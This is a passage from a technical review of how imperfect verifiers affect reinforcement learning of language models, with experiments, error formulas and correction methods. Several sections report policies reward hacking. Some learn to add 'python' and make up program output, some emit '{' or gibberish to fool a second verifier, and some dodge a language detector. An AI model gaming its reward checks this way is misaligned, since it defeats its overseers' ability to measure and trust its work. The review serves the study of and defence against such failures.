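They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and validating it on another 594. They took each program's test results as ground truth and flipped its reward at random with fixed probabilities. Training used GRPO with eight programs per problem and no KL penalty, and they ran each setting five times. Before training, the policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

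| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training with the error rates in the 0.7 row, which match the worked case, kept almost three quarters of the improvement. The results strongly support the claim about the sign of J. They don't show that noisy runs eventually catch up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the runs were still at different levels.

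The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because s depends on the type of error. At a true pass rate of 12.8%, J/s is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The difference is smaller in groups of eight because, with only false negatives, about 73% of groups would contain no recorded pass and give no update. At a true pass rate of 87.2%, the two figures swap. Rad and colleagues advise particular caution with false positives, and the formula suggests that this applies mainly to problems that the policy usually fails.

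False negatives do more harm late in training. Without them, the rewards in a group become nearly identical as the policy approaches perfection. Dividing by their small standard deviation keeps the updates strong, so the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps. False negatives keep the rewards varying, so the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

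### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The formula assumes that an error is equally likely on every wrong response. An answer checker that accepts anything close to the right number breaks this assumption, as does a judge that accepts any response with a certain opening. These errors are systematic, because they depend on what the prompt or response contains. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid them, so the error rates change during training.

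In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers (for example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four responses to each. The table shows the percentage of new questions that each trained policy answered correctly on the first attempt.

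| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
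| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

**Delay.** Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed training. The policy learned to avoid the formula marker and then improved normally. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false-negative rate started near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A designer who checked only accuracy would miss that neither policy still answered in normal English. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points below clean training, so the training budget may run out before a policy catches up.

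Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. Its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, so nearly every response earned the same reward, the advantages were zero, and the policy stopped improving. The "Certainly" trigger also led to a plateau, because the policy put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Qwen still solved 90.0% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so it mainly became less reliable.

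**Collapse.** The "python" trigger taught the policies to write a short program and then make up its output. In one example, the policy gave −33.05 as the answer to the sum above. A response with "python" always earned a reward, whereas an ordinary response earned one only when it was correct, which was about 20% of the time at first. The verifier never rejected a correct answer, so J could not fall below zero, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that training will improve accuracy when errors are systematic.

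The pattern was the same across three random seeds, with other variants of GRPO and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All this evidence comes from one arithmetic task with planted errors, and real verifiers may combine several kinds of error. Some systematic errors are too hard for the policy to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, its false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the error only delayed training. In Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, the policy likewise didn't get noticeably better at producing wrong programs that passed.

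### Which triggers are dangerous

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, let n_t be the number of responses that contain it, and let a_i be the advantage that response i would get from a perfect verifier. The conditional advantage is

$$C(t) = \frac{\text{sum of } a_i \text{ over the responses with } t}{n_t}$$

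The conditional advantage is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same prompt. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so their true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger phrase that appears in both correct responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33. If it appears in one correct response and both wrong ones, the value is −0.33.

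To test this, the researchers took 9,216 responses from the untrained OLMo model and picked 51 three-token phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the responses. They then trained one policy per phrase, using a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of these policies show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
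|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Rewarding phrases that tended to appear in correct solutions led to a plateau, even when the phrases were rare at first, because training on correct solutions made them more common. Rewarding phrases that tended to appear in wrong solutions did harm only if the phrases were common enough. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without giving an answer. The policy rewarded for "let me verify" learned to solve the problems and stopped using the phrase.

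These results also explain why a verifier with fewer errors can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and removed half of the accepted range, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of responses, but its policies finished lower, especially OLMo's. A policy that sometimes misses is safest aiming for the correct number when the verifier accepts errors in both directions, but it is safer aiming too high when the verifier accepts only errors above the correct number.

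Policies exploit a trigger less when it works only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" responses with 80% probability, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the trigger at all. Once a policy can solve most problems, it gets more reward from correct answers, which are always rewarded, than from a trigger that works half the time.

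A designer can estimate these quantities before training by having an oracle check a sample of the starting policy's responses. With 200 correct and 200 wrong responses, an estimated J of 0.7 has a 95% margin of about ±0.07 at the error rates of the worked case. The designer can then look for features that the false positives share and calculate each feature's frequency and conditional advantage. The sample has to come from the policy that will be trained, because the same reward error can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which had only held the other two models back, made this one collapse at all but the smallest tolerance tested.

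The training reward can't replace such checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a designer can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect or identify the errors that the verifier accepts. The designer needs another source of information about which responses are correct.

### What occasional use of an oracle repaired

If a perfect verifier can be run on some training steps, it can supply part of that information directly. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier once every ten steps, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but the collapse from "python" slowed only slightly. Preventing that collapse took the perfect verifier on every second step.

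In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct solutions. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so steps that used it produced no update, and all further learning came from steps with the perfect verifier. This explains why using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten was enough for a plateau. With "python", the nine faulty-verifier steps in between could still reinforce responses with made-up answers. The final policy also depends on which verifier is used, because a policy that has learned to write the trigger every time will pass any later check by the faulty verifier.

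### How much random error training tolerates

Several experiments suggest that training can tolerate a lot of random error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty. They reversed the rewards of all four responses to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50%, training failed, as expected when J is zero.

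However, this policy could gain most of that improvement without any information about which answers were correct. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "we know that" and never checked the answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the responses became so long that they were cut off. Checking the answers therefore added only about 5.6 points to the peak, and reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points. The same error rate could reduce accuracy much more on a benchmark where correct rewards matter more.

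Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also reversed the rewards of whole groups, but on short Python problems from MBPP. Qwen3 8B, trained with GRPO, reached an average validation reward of 0.890 without errors. It stayed within 1 point of that with errors in up to 20% of groups, lost about 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. Validation used only 90 problems, so the intervals are wide, and the true difference at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Wrongly formatted responses kept their penalty at every error rate, so the policy always had some correct information to learn from.

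Reversing a whole group does limited harm in GRPO because it exactly reverses the advantages. With an error probability of e, the average advantage is

$$(1-e)A + e(-A) = (1-2e)A$$

so 20% of errors leaves 60% of the signal, pointing in the right direction. If all the responses in a group are wrong, reversing them gives every response a reward of 1, which has no effect on training. Errors on individual responses are messier. In a group of wrong responses, a single error reinforces one of them as strongly as a lone correct response. Such pushes cancel out only over many updates.

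Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of error, each with a probability of 10%. The table shows the best validation reward.

| What the error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

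Most settings had only one or two runs, but both models did worse when errors affected programs separately. This contradicts Lv and colleagues' reason for reversing the rewards for whole questions, which was that errors on individual responses have minimal impact on final performance. The mathematics experiment therefore used a comparatively mild type of error. The errors of real answer checkers seem to fall between these two types. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

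Errors from a model judge can be more damaging than random errors. Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether each program would pass its tests, and used the predictions as the reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true reward peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each judge had only one run, so the results show that a judge's errors can affect training very differently from random ones, but not which errors did the damage.

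Lv and colleagues found that training also tolerated some reward error on open-ended questions, but less than in mathematics. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and one trained with a 65% accurate model by a net 25%. The least accurate model also gave less varied scores, so its weaker signal may account for some of the difference.

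### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training tolerates noisy data. They re-examined a mathematics dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (2025) whose reference answers were written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and were all supposed to be wrong. They used GPT-5 Pro to find all valid answers to each problem, then compared these with the reference answers using a symbolic checker and a model judge. They found that 16.4% of the reference answers were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the original check had missed an equivalent form.

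They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that remained. It finished 8.5 to 10 points below the same model trained on correct answers, depending on the benchmark, and did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. The gap to the model trained on correct answers grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

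With half of the training answers wrong, five variants of GRPO, including one designed to correct for noise, all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct answers. None of them improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses from human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning ordinary questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

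A wrong answer key differs from a random reversal in two ways. It rejects every correct answer, so ρ⁻ is 1 and

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - 1 = -\rho^+$$

On that question, J is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the answer in the key. A wrong key also rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so a question with reversed rewards would usually have correct ones the next time. In this dataset, the wrong answer was one that the policy already tended to give. The policy's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, so anyone watching only the training reward would think the policy was improving.

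### Which disagreements remain

The type of error explains much of the dispute, as Gupta and Joshi also conclude. The favourable results come from random reversals, and the unfavourable ones from wrong answers that match the policy's own mistakes. The correct answers hidden in the earlier dataset weaken the claims based on it but don't affect the experiments that reversed rewards. Zhu and Kang object to those experiments because practical verifiers usually give the same verdict every time. This is a good reason not to apply the results to answer keys, but it doesn't make the results wrong for random errors.

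Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large loss. On MATH-500, the best algorithm scored a little over 3 points below clean training when half of the answer keys were wrong, and Lv and colleagues saw a drop of 3.8 points when they reversed 40% of the rewards. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but "destructive" and "robust" can evidently describe losses of similar size.

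Two results don't fit J well. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, which gives a J of 0.4 and should only slow learning, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, as Gupta and Joshi note. When Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with random numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Random numbers rarely match any response, so J should be close to zero and the policy should only drift. The formula describes the average direction of the updates, and variation around that average can apparently damage a real policy.

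Random errors can also lower the final level if training uses a KL penalty. The claim that they change only the speed applies to training without one. With a penalty, Rad and colleagues show that training stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the reference model. With p₀ for the reference model's share of wrong answers, that point satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = -\kappa\,\frac{J}{s}\,p(1-p)$$

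where κ is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. A smaller J weakens the pull of the reward, so more wrong answers remain.

Suppose the reference model is wrong 75% of the time and κ is 10, an invented value. With a perfect verifier, the policy settles at 89% correct. With the verifier from the worked case, it settles at 81%, and longer training doesn't close the gap. If the penalty is ten times weaker, the two figures rise to 99.6% and 97.7%.

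The experimental evidence on this point is less clear. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), Gupta and Joshi trained with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and report that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They also left out GRPO's clip. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the penalty may account for only part of the loss. A designer could weaken the penalty to reduce the loss from random errors, but this would also let the policy move further towards any trigger it finds.

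## Correcting for reward errors during training

Random verifier errors weaken the training signal by an amount that depends on Youden's index, J, so a designer who has measured the error rates can scale the signal back up. Scaling takes almost no extra compute per rollout, but it corrects the signal only on average because it doesn't identify which individual rewards are wrong. A second verifier can find some of the wrong rewards, but the policy may learn to exploit that verifier's mistakes.

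### The backward correction

The backward correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed reward and divides the result by J:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

With a 20% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 for a pass and −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29 for a fail. A correct response passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A wrong response passes 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, and both averages match the rewards that a perfect verifier would give.

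The formula inverts the two-by-two matrix of the verifier's error probabilities, and J is that matrix's determinant. Gupta and Joshi trace the determinant's use in reinforcement learning to *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020). If J is zero, the matrix has no inverse, and the verifier's rewards contain no signal for any correction to recover.

A small positive J is also a problem, because the corrected rewards for a pass and a fail differ by 1/J. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 40% and 50%, J is 0.1, so a pass becomes 6 and a fail becomes −4. A correct response is equally likely to get either. Its average reward is still 1, but the standard deviation is 5, compared with 0.43 in the first example, so training takes far more rollouts for the policy to learn as much.

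If the correction is applied before GRPO normalises the rewards, the normalisation cancels it, as it would cancel the constants in RLTF's reward for code. Suppose two of four responses pass. The corrected rewards are 1.14, 1.14, −0.29 and −0.29, with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the correction.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

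El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, get around this by changing the number that GRPO divides by. Their verifier is a learned reward model, and the method has five steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the training problems with their correct answers, and spoil half of the answers by changing numbers or adding bugs.
2. Run the reward model on this set. The share of spoiled answers it accepts estimates ρ⁺, and the share of intact answers it rejects estimates ρ⁻.
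3. During training, sample five responses per prompt, and count a positive score from the reward model as a pass.
4. Apply the backward correction and subtract the group's mean.
5. For Dr. GRPO, use the result as the advantage. For GRPO, divide it by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have.

The estimate in the last step is the square root of

$$Z = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-\bar r)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2}$$

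where r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward. The first term is the variance of the corrected rewards, and the second is the part that comes from the verifier's mistakes. Z can come out negative in a small group, so the method sets a small positive minimum.

The correction works on average over many groups, but in a single group it may double the push towards a mistake. Suppose only one response in a group of five passes, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Plain GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2. After correction, its reward is 1.14, the group's mean is zero and √Z is 0.29, so its advantage becomes +4. But at this false-positive rate, five wrong responses would also produce one pass on average, so the response that passed may be wrong.

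How many labelled answers the calibration needs depends heavily on J. To estimate J to within a share δ of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − η, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\log\frac{4}{\eta}$$

correct answers and as many wrong ones. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, that is about 1,790 of each when J is 0.7 and 9,740 when J is 0.3. El Mansouri and colleagues had 747 of each for mathematics, which guarantees an error of at most 18% to 24%. The guarantee is cautious, and the usual approximation gives about half that. A larger worry is that a correct solution with one number changed may look quite different from the policy's own mistakes. The method also keeps the same rates throughout training, although the policy's responses change.

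The table shows percent accuracy with Dr. GRPO on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and programming (APPS). All error rates come from the calibration step.

| Task and policy | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-0.6B | 21.6 | 32.4 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-0.6B | 2.0 | 39.2 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | 21.6 | 32.4 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
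| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0 | 39.2 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Programming, Qwen3-0.6B | 53.0 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Programming, Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The largest gains were 6.7 points in arithmetic and 1.5 in programming. The correction also helped in all 16 of the main Dr. GRPO comparisons with artificially flipped rewards, so it very probably has some effect. In a short test with the usual clips restored, the correction still added 2 to 8 points, but a very tight clip removed most of the gain.

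The size of the effect is much less certain. With GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the backward correction with ordinary normalisation, which gives the same advantages as no correction. Yet with one reward model, accuracy was 72.8% with this correction and 76.5% without it. They take this as a sign that the method needs both of its parts, but two runs with the same advantages can differ only by chance or through small numerical details. If chance alone can produce a gap of 3.7 points, individual gains of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence that the correction helps. Chance might also explain why Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards but only 65.7% with perfect ones, although they suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation.

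### Whether a higher learning rate would do the same

With Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.43 when J is 0.7. Raising the learning rate by 43% would arguably have the same effect.

Without a KL penalty, the objection is right that a higher learning rate can compensate for random errors. With a KL penalty, random errors also lower the accuracy at which training settles, as El Mansouri and colleagues prove for a fixed penalty weight β. A higher learning rate doesn't change that accuracy, because it scales the reward and penalty terms equally. Dividing by J raises it, because only the reward term is scaled up.

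But a weaker penalty does that too. Multiplying the reward term by 1/J is equivalent to multiplying β by J and the learning rate by 1/J. The change in learning rate would matter little, because the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient. These experiments used a β of 0.01, so with a J of 0.7, the corrected run should behave much like an uncorrected one with a β of 0.007. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but a designer could run it by trying a few values of β, without estimating any error rates.

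The GRPO version's multiplier varies between prompts, an effect that neither setting can reproduce. With a 20% false positive rate, a 10% false negative rate and a perfect estimate of the true standard deviation, the correction multiplies the advantages by 1.6 on prompts that the policy solves 25% of the time and by 2.8 on those it solves 5% of the time. The multiplier is larger on hard prompts because false positives inflate the observed standard deviation most there, which shrinks the uncorrected advantages.

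Extra computation doesn't seem to make up for reward errors. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with artificial verifier errors and varied the number of rollouts per prompt. The accuracy gap between noisy and error-free runs persisted as the number of rollouts grew. But more rollouts aren't the same as more training steps, so this doesn't settle whether a noisy run without a KL penalty would eventually catch up.

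### The forward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive both the backward correction and a forward one, which doesn't divide by J and needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each response's effect on the policy so that the average update points in the same direction as with perfect rewards. The simplest weights that do this are

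$$w = \begin{cases}\rho^- & \text{for a pass}\\ \rho^- - 1 & \text{for a fail}\end{cases}$$

With a false-negative rate of 10%, a pass counts as +0.1 and a fail as −0.9. A correct response then receives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. With a false-positive rate of 20%, a wrong response averages 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J. Training makes wrong responses less likely, so correct ones become more likely. The false-positive rate affects only the strength of this effect, so the designer doesn't have to know it.

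These weights differ from the raw reward only by a constant, and subtracting the group's mean would cancel that difference. Gupta and Joshi explain that the forward correction therefore has to come after normalisation. For the same reason, when errors are random, the weights don't change the average update, which already had the right direction. They instead change how much the updates vary from batch to batch. Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable than the backward one under heavy noise.

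To estimate the false-negative rate during training, the method sends about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 responses, all correctly, and the small model overturns 7 of 70 sampled rejections. About 70 of the 700 rejected responses are then correct, so the false-negative rate is 70 / 370, or 19%.

Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the two corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule-based reward. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

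If a verifier never rejects a correct response, the forward weights become 0 for a pass and −1 for a fail, so the model learns only from rejected responses. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) develops this idea for verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances aren't, such as the public tests of a programming problem. Those tests rejected 82% to 91% of the wrong programs, whereas a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Learning from rejections alone therefore provides much less training signal when the model checks itself.

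### When errors depend on the question

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Suppose half the questions have whole-number answers and the other half have answers in words. The checker accepts every correct answer in the first half but rejects 60% of correct answers in the second. The average false-negative rate is 30%, so with Dr. GRPO the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1.43. The signal becomes 1.43 times its error-free level for the first half and 0.57 times for the second, so it is still 2.5 times as strong for the first half as for the second. Separate rates for each type of question would fix this, but El Mansouri and colleagues leave that to future work.

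Wrong answer keys are worse, because they make J negative on the affected questions, so dividing by a positive average J strengthens the push towards the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with wrong keys, and it failed even though they gave it the true noise rates, which a designer wouldn't normally have. Training with it on the uncorrected BIRD database questions gave accuracy 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than training on the corrected ones, and for GPT-OSS-120B it was clearly worse than plain GRPO.

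A method that changes the labels is more likely to correct such errors. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* observes that a wrong label affects training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. Its method refines the labels as training proceeds and yields average gains of 3.6% to 3.9% on mathematics benchmarks.

According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has published a test of either correction against errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Error rates measured before training would soon be out of date in that case, because they would change as the policy learned.

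### Rechecking rejected answers

In mathematics, the most common reward errors are easier to find than to model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. When the checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder dataset. For example, they can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, so the problem is likely to grow as the policy improves.

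Changing the checker's settings removes some of these errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was meant to handle. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

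A language model can recheck the answers that the rules reject. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 rejected answers from a large mathematics dataset and counted 38.5% as correct because two language models both accepted them. A manual review of 200 of these accepted answers found one mistake. The researchers also counted some rounded answers as correct, such as 85.71 for 600/7, which a designer might prefer to reject.

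These false negatives matter most early in training. The rule-based checker found no correct response for 50% of prompts, whereas the language models found none for 35%. The 15% of prompts on which they differed could have contributed to the update but didn't.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer only "True" or "False", and used it to check rejected answers during GRPO training. This check added 6% to the training cost. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

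| Policy and verifier | Hard-to-verify questions | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

The gains average 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of each comes from the first column, a benchmark the researchers built from answers that rules tend to misjudge. Across the other three columns, the gains average only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions were also ones that had produced false negatives, so a typical dataset would probably benefit less.

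Huang and colleagues used the same arrangement with a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second verifier. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

### When the second verifier gets hacked

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned their second verifier for the task. On rejected answers, its recall (the share of correct answers it recognised) rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 68% to 73%. But it worked less well as a reward than the version without fine-tuning. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, the oracle, fell sharply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such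 as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The policy's best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone.

The rules would have rejected all of those answers, but the second verifier rechecks the answers that the rules reject. Even without hacking, a low false positive rate can mean that many rewards go to wrong answers when the policy is weak. Suppose the rules reject 15% of correct answers and all wrong ones, and the second verifier then accepts 60% of the rejected correct answers and 5% of the rejected wrong ones. If the policy solves 5% of its problems, half of the rewarded answers are wrong, even though the second verifier has raised J from 0.85 to 0.89.

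Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning seem safer. One of these, xVerify-3B, accepted at most about 1% of the answers in any of six main groups of attacks, whereas the fine-tuned verifier accepted 11% to 35%. During training, xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's. However, the training result covers only one policy on one dataset, and that policy did not exploit the general reasoning model either, even though simple symbols fooled that model 24% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw.

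### Fitting a reward model to unreliable preferences

When the reward comes from a learned model, the errors can start in the preference labels. One remedy, which El Mansouri and colleagues cite from work by Bukharin and colleagues (2024), gives each preference pair an extra offset δ that can account for a surprising label. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \delta\big) + \lambda\,|\delta|$$

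and the penalty λ keeps most offsets at zero. The effect is to cap how hard any one pair can pull on the scores. Suppose the reward model puts the chosen response 1.8 points below the rejected one. Normally that pair would pull with a strength of 0.86, but with λ at 0.3 it pulls with 0.3. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 1.8 points has a pull of only 0.14, so the cap doesn't affect it. But a label can also be surprising because the reward model is wrong, and the method then weakens the evidence that would have corrected it.

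Other methods, including ensembles, act later, when the policy trains on the scores. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model's reliability depends on the score it gives, and they filtered out the responses with the least reliable scores. None of these methods adds information about kinds of response missing from the preference data.

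### When each remedy is worth its cost

A designer with a rule-based answer checker should start by adjusting its settings, since this adds no training time. Adding a second verifier increases training time by 6% to 26%, which is worthwhile if many answers contain words, units or long expressions. If nearly all the answers are whole numbers, a second verifier mostly gives the policy a new way to cheat. The designer should test the verifier on empty and garbled answers before using it, and during training a stronger model should review a sample of the cases where it overturns the checker's rejections. The verifier also needs to be highly accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

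The backward and forward corrections make the most sense when the designer can't improve the verifier, the errors look random and training uses a KL penalty. Even then, it is simpler to try a slightly weaker penalty first. If J is below about 0.3, calibration may take thousands of labelled answers, and that labelling would probably be more useful for building a better verifier. If the errors come from wrong answer keys, the effort should go into correcting the keys.

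## Training against a model that scores reasoning steps

Even a perfect answer checker judges only the final answer. The policy earns full reward if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a reward of 0 doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward model (PRM) addresses both problems by scoring each step. However, it is learned, so it has the weaknesses of other learned rewards, and the policy can exploit them at every step.

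### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often models reach right answers through faulty reasoning. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and had people check the steps of 200 correctly answered problems per model. One model saw five worked examples and otherwise learned only from whether its final answers were right. It got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and 19.8% of its right answers contained at least one wrong step. Another model, which had learned to imitate human solutions, got 22.3% of the problems wrong, but only 11.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step. The two models would look nearly equal if only their final answers were checked. The percentages for wrong steps are rough, because annotators often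 disagreed about individual steps.

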